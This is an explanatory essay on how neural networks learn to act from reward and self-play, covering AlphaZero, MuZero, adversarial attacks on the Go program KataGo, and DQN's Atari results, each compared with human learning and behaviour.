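# Can a large neural network that starts from random weights learn to interact with its environment as people do?

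## The question, and how a network learns to act

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns incoming numbers, such as the brightness of the points on a screen, into outgoing numbers, such as a score for each possible move in a game. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, determine which outputs it produces from its inputs. Small networks have a few thousand weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. Engineers usually set the weights at random before training, so at first the outputs bear no useful relation to the inputs. Training then changes the weights in small steps until the outputs serve a purpose. If the outputs are actions, the trained network can move a chess piece or bend a robot's knee.

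Whether a large network that starts from random weights can learn to interact with its environment as people do is really two questions. The first is whether training can produce the behaviour people show when they find their way around, recover from a mistake or apply a skill in a situation they have never met. Experiments bear directly on this. The second is whether, if a trained network did behave this way, it would be right to say that it thinks, has goals or understands what it is doing. Someone can accept that the network behaves this way and still deny that those descriptions apply. It is also possible to accept that a system thinks while finding it quite unlike a human being. Some philosophers would look first at how the behaviour came about, because they hold that thought governs behaviour only where learning has set up the link between the two.

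Researchers have trained networks to play board games and video games, to act in simulated worlds and to control robots. They have trained some networks on something like a newborn's experience, and others on human text before teaching them to act. The underlying method is much the same in each case.

### Weights, random starts and gradient descent

A network's architecture consists of its units, the layers they form and the connections between them. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on the connection that carried it, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Designers choose the architecture before training, and training usually does not change it.

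The weights start out random so that the units in a layer can learn different things. If all the weights in a layer started out equal, every unit in it would compute the same thing, receive the same correction and remain identical to the others. "Random" describes the weights and little else, because the architecture, the form of the input and the training procedure are all set before training begins. An architecture can also favour some solutions over others. For example, many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised anywhere in the picture. Researchers have long disputed how much of a system's later success comes from such built-in knowledge.

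Gradient descent is the usual method for changing the weights. For each weight, it calculates how a measure of error would change if that weight became slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and *w* starts at a random value of 0.5. The output is 1, and the squared error is 25. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (1 − 6) × 2 = −20, so the error falls as *w* rises. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* goes up by 0.05 × 20 = 1, to 1.5. The output is now 3 and the squared error is 9. The next step brings *w* to 2.1 and the squared error to 3.24, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero. A large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way, using backpropagation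 to calculate all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input.

This example had a correct answer, as a labeled photograph does. But usually nobody can say which action is correct for a player halfway through a game or a robot halfway through a step, so training needs some other source of correction.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The learner receives an observation and uses its policy, a rule stored in the network's weights, to choose an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action, and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. This loop repeats, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over time.

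The designers of this loop decide what the learner observes, which actions it can take and what earns reward. The reward is easy to get wrong. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces could learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game, so the usual reward in chess is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Specialists commonly call increasing the total reward the learner's "goal". Every reinforcement learner has a goal in this technical sense by definition, so using the word does not show whether the system has goals as people do.

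Learning from reward poses two difficulties. The first is that the learner must repeat actions that have earned reward, yet it can find better ones only by trying actions whose value it does not know. A common remedy is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action occasionally. The second difficulty is that reward can be delayed. A game of forty moves may bring a single reward at the end, and the learner must divide the credit among the moves. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

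The temporal-difference error is the standard tool for the second difficulty. Let *Q(s,a)* stand for the learner's current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The total is discounted: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. After acting, the learner has received a reward *R* and is in a new situation *s'*, where it takes an action *a'*. The error is

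R + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a).

The first two terms form a revised estimate, made one step later, that includes the reward the learner has just observed. The last term is the old estimate. A positive error means that things turned out better than the old estimate implied. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to *Q(s,a)*, and that fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose a learner faces a task with two steps. It first opens a door in a hallway, which gives no reward. It then presses a button in the room beyond, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0.

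On the first pass, opening the door gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and its value stays at 0. Pressing the button ends the task, so there is no later value to add. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of pressing the button rises by half of that, to 5. On the second pass, opening the door gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, because pressing the button now has a value of 5. The value of opening the door rises to 2.25. Pressing the button gives an error of 10 − 5 = 5, and its value rises to 7.5.

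| Pass | Value of opening the door | Value of pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| After many passes | 9 | 10 |

Opening the door produced no reward itself, but its value rose because it leads to a situation where a valuable action is available. Credit thus moves backwards from the reward to the actions that made it possible. In this simplest form of the method, credit moves back one step per pass, so the first action in a chain of a hundred steps would receive none until the hundredth pass. This is partly why learning from rare rewards takes so much experience. Variants of the method carry credit back several steps at a time.

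A learner could instead wait until the end and credit each action with whatever followed it. This would be quicker in the two-step task, since opening the door would reach 4.5 after a single pass. The temporal-difference method has the advantage when outcomes vary. Suppose a learner has come to a crossroads twenty times and found food beyond it fifteen times. It has used a certain new path to the crossroads only once, on a day when there was no food. Judged by that outcome alone, the new path has a value of 0. The temporal-difference method moves the path's value toward the value of the crossroads, so repeated updating brings it to 0.75 (with food worth 1 and no discount). This is the better estimate if the chance of food does not depend on how the learner arrived.

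Changing one term in the formula can change how the learner behaves. The version above, called Sarsa, uses the action that the learner actually takes next. Another version, Q-learning, uses the best available next action, whether or not the learner takes it. In a standard test, a simulated walker crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a fall subtracts 100, and one step in ten is random. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge, and the random steps sometimes send the walker over. Sarsa takes the random steps into account and learns a longer route further from the edge, which an observer might call more cautious, and it collects more reward during training.

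The values described so far could be stored in a table with one entry for each situation and action. Backgammon has about 10^20 positions, far too many to list or visit, so a network replaces the table. Gradient descent then treats the revised estimate as if it were correct and changes each weight in proportion to the temporal-difference error and to that weight's influence on *Q(s,a)*. Each change also alters the estimates for other situations that rely on the same weights, so the network can respond sensibly to a position it has never met, but also badly to one that only superficially resembles those it trained on. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s learned in roughly this way and reached about the level of the best human players. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it brings more reward than expected.

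A system can learn from reward without a neural network. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie described MENACE, a set of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held beads whose colours stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random, made that move, and after the game added or removed beads in the boxes used, depending on the result. MENACE had a policy, received reward and improved with practice, but few people would say that the matchboxes wanted to win. Learning from reward is therefore not enough, on its own, to justify saying that a system thinks or wants something.

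### Turing's unorganised machines and child machine

The idea of educating a random network is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory first published in 1968, Alan Turing described what he called unorganised machines. The simplest kind, the A-type, consisted of identical units wired together largely at random. Each unit took two signals and gave out a 0 if both were 1, and a 1 otherwise. In a passage that Copeland and Proudfoot reproduce, Turing called such a machine "about the simplest model of a nervous system" with randomly arranged neurons, and observed that its behaviour could become very complicated with many units. He also suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an unorganised machine.

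The B-type machine added a small device to every connection that let an outside trainer change what the connection did. Turing described such training as interference that mimics education. He expected that it could organise a large enough network to do anything a general-purpose computer can do. He also proposed simulating both the network and its training on a computer, as nearly all such work does today.

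Turing also sketched a machine that learned from pleasure and pain. Where its instructions were incomplete, it chose an action at random and recorded the choice tentatively. A pain signal cancelled all the tentative records, and a pleasure signal made them all permanent. This is a form of reinforcement learning, but it handles the credit-assignment problem crudely, because each signal applies to every tentative choice, whether or not that choice contributed to the result. The temporal-difference error improves on this by giving each action its own graded correction. Turing's sketch also lacked gradient descent, and it is hard to see how he could have trained a network of any size without it.

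Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to build a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the whole program, if they threw nothing away. It seemed more practical to him to program a child's mind and then teach it. He argued that an adult mind is the result of its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and that the programmer might supply only the initial state. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

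Turing offered the notebook as a guess rather than a theory of infancy. He introduced it with "presumably" and hoped there was little enough mechanism to program easily. He did not expect the first design to work, so the experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned and try another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference built in. So even in this early proposal, the designer does much of the work before any learning starts.

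Turing was equally guarded about reward. He defined a reward signal as one that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal as one that makes them less likely. He noted that this definition presupposes no feelings in the machine. He also saw that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information the pupil can receive. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. In modern terms, a win or a loss at the end of a game conveys at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, however many moves the game contained. Turing concluded that the pupil would also need other channels, in particular a language in which to receive instructions.

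Turing reported teaching one child machine a few things himself, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot connect that remark with the machines of his 1948 report. The experience may have led him to observe that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, even while able to predict its behaviour to some extent. People who train large networks are still usually in that position. They can read every weight, but a list of weights does not plainly show what the network has learned.

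### Human-level scores and humanlike behaviour

In his 1950 paper, Turing also proposed a way to handle the second half of the question. He thought "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and has to decide which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Because the messages are typed, appearance and voice can't affect the decision, and the game tests only intellectual capacities.

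One of Turing's specimen exchanges asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the reply is 105621. The correct sum is 105721, although Turing does not point out the error. A pocket calculator would do far better, but its speed and accuracy would immediately show that it was not a person. The example illustrates the difference between a human-level score and humanlike behaviour, which reports of progress often conflate. A system has a human-level score if it equals people on some agreed measure, such as games won or points collected. Its behaviour is humanlike if it resembles people in the mistakes it makes, in what it finds easy or hard, and in how it copes when the task changes. The slow, wrong answer in Turing's example is somewhat humanlike in this sense, even though it fails as arithmetic.

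Turing accepted that his game put machines at a disadvantage. A machine might fail it even while doing something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection a very strong one, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built that played well. On that reply, success in the game would be evidence of thought, though failure would be little evidence against it.

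Most published results are scores, which are much easier to collect than evidence that a network acts as people do. Two systems with the same score may have needed very different amounts of practice to reach it. Any comparison with people should therefore include sample efficiency, the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. This is hard to count fairly, because an adult who picks up a new game brings years of other experience to it.

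### Five questions for each case

A result from any of these systems is hard to interpret until five things about it are clear.

1. What was random at the start? In some systems it is every weight. In others it is only a part that engineers attach to a network they have already trained, and then the random start explains much less.
2. What did the designers supply? Besides the architecture and the reward, this can include the rules of a game, a simulator that allows practice at many times real speed, or recordings of people doing the task.
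3. What was learned? The answer may be a policy, a set of value estimates or a world model, which is a learned internal model that predicts what will follow from an action. Good performance alone does not show which of these a network has, and researchers have to test for it.
4. How does the system compare with people? Its score matters here, and so do its typical mistakes, the amount of experience it needed, and whether the people and the machine had the same information and the same time to act.
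5. Where does it fail? If a skill collapses when a colour changes or an opponent does something odd, the network has probably learned a narrower regularity than its score suggested. A person in the same position would often notice that something had changed and adjust.

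## Go and chess learned by self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's networks had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by self-play, in which a system plays against current or earlier versions of itself.

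*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that began with random weights, received the rules but no advice on strategy, and beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. A fuller account appeared in *Science* in 2018. Neither program trained on human games, so their skill must have come from their own play or from something the designers built in.

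### From random weights to strong play

The network takes in a board position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value, between −1 and +1, estimates the result of the game for the player about to move.

The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations by simulating them. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves for both sides until it reaches a position it has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the search carries the value back along the line. At every step on the way, the search picks the move with the highest score on a formula of this kind:

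Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here *Q* is the average value of the simulations that have tried the move, *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *n* is the number of those that tried the move, and *c* is a constant. Early on, the second term favours moves with a high *P*. As *n* grows, that term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on *Q*.

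In its training games, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, then chose a move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that had tried it. At the start of each search, it mixed random noise into its initial move probabilities so that it sometimes explored moves it had rated poorly.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 800 simulations, the search has tried A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, because the lines beginning with B turned out better than the network had estimated. Dividing these counts by 800 gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, which become the target for the network's first output. The target for the second output is the final result of the game. If the network gave the position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)²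 = 0.81.

Gradient descent reduces both errors together. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where *z* is the result, *v* the predicted value, π the search's recommendation, *p* the network's probabilities and θ the weights. The last term, whose *c* is a different constant from the one in the search, keeps the weights from growing too large. In the example, the middle term starts at about 1.10 and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly.

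This works because the search chooses better moves than the network that guides it would choose alone. The search looks ahead using the exact rules, so it can reveal that a move that looks good loses a piece three moves later. Training then teaches the network to approximate the result of 800 simulations in a single pass, so the next search starts from better guesses. The first useful information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine who has won. Credit then spreads to earlier positions, as in the two-step task.

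### Match results and the cost of practice

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, using 1,600 simulations to choose each move. After about 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It then beat AlphaGo Master, which had defeated leading professionals online, by 89 games to 11.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero then played 100-game matches against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days in Go.

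| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

Some chess programmers objected that a fixed minute per move and little memory had handicapped Stockfish. The 2018 paper addressed this objection with a match of 1,000 games under tournament time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

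The training times are short only because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games in parallel. A person who played ten games of chess a day for seventy years would play about 255,000 games. AlphaZero played 44 million, more than 170 times as many, whereas grandmasters reach their level after a small fraction of those 255,000.

The programs also learned skills in a different order from people. Beginners in Go learn about ladders, a simple chase across the board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. DeepMind also trained a network on human experts' moves for comparison. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but won fewer games. This suggests that self-play produced a stronger but less humanlike player.

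AlphaZero was closer to people than earlier chess programs in how selectively it searched. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search to promising lines. Silver and colleagues called this arguably a more "human-like" approach, although no person examines nearly that many positions a second. The search still contributed a great deal. The largest AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice, on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of about ten to one. The lower rating is roughly that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The network was therefore already very good without search, but the superhuman results depended on a search procedure that programmers wrote.

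### What the designers supplied

The weights started out random, but the designers fixed much of the structure around them. They supplied the search procedure, the training method and a convolutional network, a weight-sharing design common in image networks. They encoded the position as a stack of grids that matched the board's shape. Chess used 119 grids, which showed where each type of piece stood over the last eight positions, whether castling was still legal, and so on. The designers also chose what the outputs meant, with one number for each of 4,672 ways to pick up a piece and put it down.

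The search used the rules of the game to determine which position would follow from any move, when a game was over and who had won. The program also used the rules to set the probability of illegal moves to zero. Two minor settings drew on knowledge of the particular game. The amount of exploration noise depended on the typical number of legal moves, and chess and shogi games that ran far beyond the usual length ended as draws.

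AlphaGo Zero also benefited from the symmetry of the Go board. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change which player is ahead, so the designers turned every training position into eight. AlphaZero didn't do this, since chess lacks these symmetries, but at Go it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

### Marcus on the blank slate

DeepMind described the learning as *tabula rasa*, meaning from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this overstates the case. He treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero's designers built in tree search, convolution, the board's structure, the rules and the Go symmetries. They also knew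 both Go and the history of computer Go very well.

Marcus's best evidence is a comparison with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no rules, no tree search, and no game-specific representation beyond the pixels, score and joystick moves. He thinks that program could not have learned Go at the highest level. If so, some of AlphaGo Zero's superiority at Go came from its additional built-in structure. He acknowledges that he is assuming the Atari program would fail, since DeepMind had not published a test of it on Go.

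Marcus also proposed ten things that an artificial system might need to have from the start:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between a type and its individual instances
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals
- a way to represent what objects allow one to do with them
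- contiguity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, by which a pattern counts as the same wherever it appears
- a capacity for weighing costs against benefits

He later thought he should have added time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about the list in a 2017 debate, LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. AlphaZero does little to settle that dispute. Its convolution supplies translational invariance, and its tree search is one kind of structured representation, but a board game hardly requires most of the other items.

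One reply to Marcus is that most of what the designers supplied is either general or just the rules. Tree search and gradient descent contain no chess strategy. The same network design and nearly the same settings worked for Go, chess and shogi, even though convolution suits chess less well than Go because a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver and colleagues also tried a simpler encoding of moves in chess and shogi, which trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same final result. Human players also have to learn the rules from someone.

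This reply answers any suggestion that the designers built in expert knowledge of the games, but it is weaker against the objection that they gave AlphaZero the rules. A person who knows the rules of chess can work out a few moves ahead, slowly and with errors, while AlphaZero could compute the exact consequence of any sequence of moves. Few situations outside board games allow that. Marcus is also right that people are far more flexible. A Go player can say whether the board is symmetrical, try to lose on purpose, or learn a new game from a short explanation, and AlphaZero could do none of these things.

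Later work has weakened some of his examples. Marcus doubted that a program could play on boards of different sizes without retraining, but KataGo, which learns much as AlphaZero does, uses one network for many board sizes and rule sets. Skill at one game still does not transfer to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

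### MuZero and the missing rules

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepMind's next program, MuZero. It searches with a world model it has learned instead of with the rules, which were the most important thing supplied to the previous program.

MuZero has three learned parts. The first converts the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third turns any hidden state into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does with a real position. The search runs entirely on these hidden states. MuZero is trained to predict the reward, the value and the search's choice of move, not to reconstruct the board, so the hidden states can omit anything that doesn't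 affect those predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record for overall performance across 57 Atari games. MuZero needed fewer rules than AlphaZero, which counts against Marcus's expectation that a system able to play both kinds of game would need more built-in machinery than either of the earlier systems.

MuZero is only a partial answer to him, because tree search and convolution were still built in. The real game still supplied each new position, the legal moves at the point where a search began, and the final result. Each game also had its own separately trained network. MuZero learned how its actions would turn out, as people must, but within a setup that fixed what counted as an observation, an action and a success. Some philosophers would ask whether choosing a move for what it leads to already counts as acting for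 a reason.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A network could in principle play chess well by relying on regularities that no person would recognise. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. For each position in a large set, they calculated the values of concepts such as the balance of material, the safety of the king and whether one side had a particular threat. They then tested whether a simple linear formula, called a probe, could recover each concept from the activity of the network's units, at every layer and at many stages of training.

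Many chess concepts that were hard to recover from the raw input were easy to recover from the trained network. Material was the first to influence AlphaZero's value estimate, and the relative values it gave the pieces settled close to those in chess primers. Subtler concepts, such as piece mobility and king safety, became important later. People usually learn chess in a similar order. Openings developed differently, since human players began with a few favourite first moves and broadened their choice over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began by playing every first move about equally often and then narrowed its choice.

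A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. The link between material and the value estimate is stronger evidence of use, because it concerns how the network evaluates a position. The network learned some human concepts through self-play, but this finding doesn't show how much of its knowledge those concepts cover.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied the remainder by searching the network's internal activity for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it improved the choices of a weaker version of the network, and if it fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

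Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to another set, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher in the last stage than in the first. This suggests that the network held knowledge that was new to experts but that people could learn. The evidence is suggestive at most, since there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

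### Losing to a weak player

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a serious problem with taking these results as evidence that a program like AlphaZero understands its game roughly as an expert does, only better. Wang and colleagues trained a second network, also from random weights, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, and the attacker had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position.

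The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker was a poor enough player that human amateurs beat it. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end consumer computer.

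The attacker builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it until the whole ring can be captured. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

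One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, including one in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur could do the same. Setting up the ring takes some skill, but a player needs very little to notice the danger. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out that a weak human could easily win some of the positions that KataGo loses.

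### Whether retraining cures the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program with a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, made a more thorough attempt, first testing later KataGo networks that had trained more on the dangerous positions. A new attacker using a larger ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of games when KataGo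 ran 512 simulations per move, but did much worse against deeper search.

They next trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. The final attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 simulations, after using about a quarter as much computing. A newly trained attacker won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had made the program harder to exploit without removing the flaw.

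Their third defence replaced convolution with a vision transformer, which lets any part of the board influence any other directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolution, which works on small neighbourhoods, caused the error. The new program played at about top human level but lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it, so convolution cannot be the only cause. The result also bears on Marcus's argument, because the network learned Go by self-play without convolution, though it learned more slowly and played worse with the same amount of search.

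A likelier explanation is that self-play gives the network too little practice with rings. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research on the forum LessWrong, noted that rings are rare when the program plays itself. They also vary widely in size, in what they enclose and in how many empty points each group has left. The network gets enough practice at ordinary fights between groups, but what it learns there does not carry over well to rings.

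A person's defence against one variant does carry over to the others. Tseng and colleagues observe that the variants look much alike to human players and are about equally easy to defend against, and that a novice can learn the defence from a brief explanation. The person applies a general fact, that a group with no empty points beside it is lost, to whatever shape is on the board. The network behaves as if it had learned many partial versions of that fact, each reliable only in positions like those it was trained on. The same holds for the two-stone error. The developer found that changing the rule on repetition did not change the network's predictions in those positions, although the rule was part of its input.

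The comparison somewhat favors people. Nobody has trained an attacker on millions of games against one human whose memory was wiped after each game, and people might have blind spots that such an attacker would find. KataGo could not learn between games, while a person who lost the same way twice would look for the reason. Even so, human players of modest strength avoid the particular errors KataGo made. How today's networks would fare is less clear, because KataGo's training has continued since these tests and a strong new network appeared in April 2026.

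KataGo remains extremely strong against ordinary human play. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin, the top-ranked human player, thinks people cannot beat it on even terms. In July 2026 he beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game. He won the deciding game with quiet, territorial play, and afterwards remarked in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A human expert who gives a weaker player a head start will often set traps that the opponent may fail to see. Self-play does little to reward such traps, because an opponent with the same weights and search will usually detect them.

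## Video games learned from the screen

A person and a network can face much the same task in a video game. Both have the same screen, the same controls and the goal of raising the same score, and neither has to know the rules beforehand. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues made this comparison on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Their program, DQN (deep Q-network), which Marcus contrasted with AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and used no recordings of human play. An earlier version, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), had learned seven games and outscored a human expert on three.

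### From pixels to joystick moves

DQN receives four recent frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. A convolutional network turns these 28,224 numbers into one value for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allows. These values are the estimates *Q(s,a)*, with the change in the game's score as the reward. DQN usually takes the action with the highest value. At first all its actions are random, but the random share falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

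The training method is Q-learning with gradient descent, which reduces the squared error

(R + γ max Q⁻(s',a') − Q(s,a))².

The maximum is over the possible next actions *a'*, and γ is 0.99. *Q⁻* comes from an older copy of the network that the program updates only occasionally. Without this copy, raising the value of one situation would often raise the value of the similar situation that follows it, which would raise the target too, and the estimates could keep rising. A second precaution, experience replay, stores the last million frames and trains on random samples from them. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a player who keeps moving left sees only the left side of the screen, so learning from frames in order could keep the network repeating the same behavior.

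In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, for example, DQN learned to assign every action a value of about 0.7 when the ball is some way off. As the ball approaches and the paddle has to rise to meet it, "up" keeps a high value and "down" drops to −0.9, close to the score of −1 for losing a point.

In Breakout, where a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball could bounce behind the wall. Its value estimate rose from about 17 to about 21 just before the ball broke through. DQN has no world model and never predicts the next screen, though an observer might call this planning. Credit from earlier breakthroughs could have moved back to the actions before them, as it moved from the button to the door in the two-step task.

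The designers supplied convolution, the score, the number of possible actions and, in games with lives, the number of lives left. They chose the training settings by testing them on five of the games. During training they counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit all 49 games. As a result, DQN's training did not distinguish large gains from small ones.

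To compare DQN with people, Mnih and colleagues had a professional games tester practise each game for about two hours and then play about 20 rounds of up to five minutes. They used a scale on which random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, and counted 75% or more as human-level. DQN reached that level on 29 games, after about 38 days of play on each. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring any points.

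Each game had its own network, and *Learning to Play* reports that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The result therefore shows that one learning method suits many games, but not that one network can play them all.

### Frostbite

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues examined Frostbite, one of the games that DQN played badly. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A floe adds a piece only while it is white, and it turns blue after the jump. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before time runs out. Fish earn extra points, while geese, bears and the water are fatal.

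The professional tester averaged 4,335 points, and the table gives other scores as a share of that average. It includes scores from two of the researchers, who each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube before starting.

| Player | Experience of Frostbite | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 1.5% |
| DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| DQN with improved replay | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
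| DQN with improved replay | 116 hours | 19% |
| DQN with improved replay | 231 hours | 46% |
| DQN with improved replay | full training | 83% |
| First researcher | about 5 minutes | 81% |
| First researcher | about 15 minutes | 180% |
| Second researcher | about 5 minutes | 94% |
| Second researcher | at most 20 minutes | 155% |

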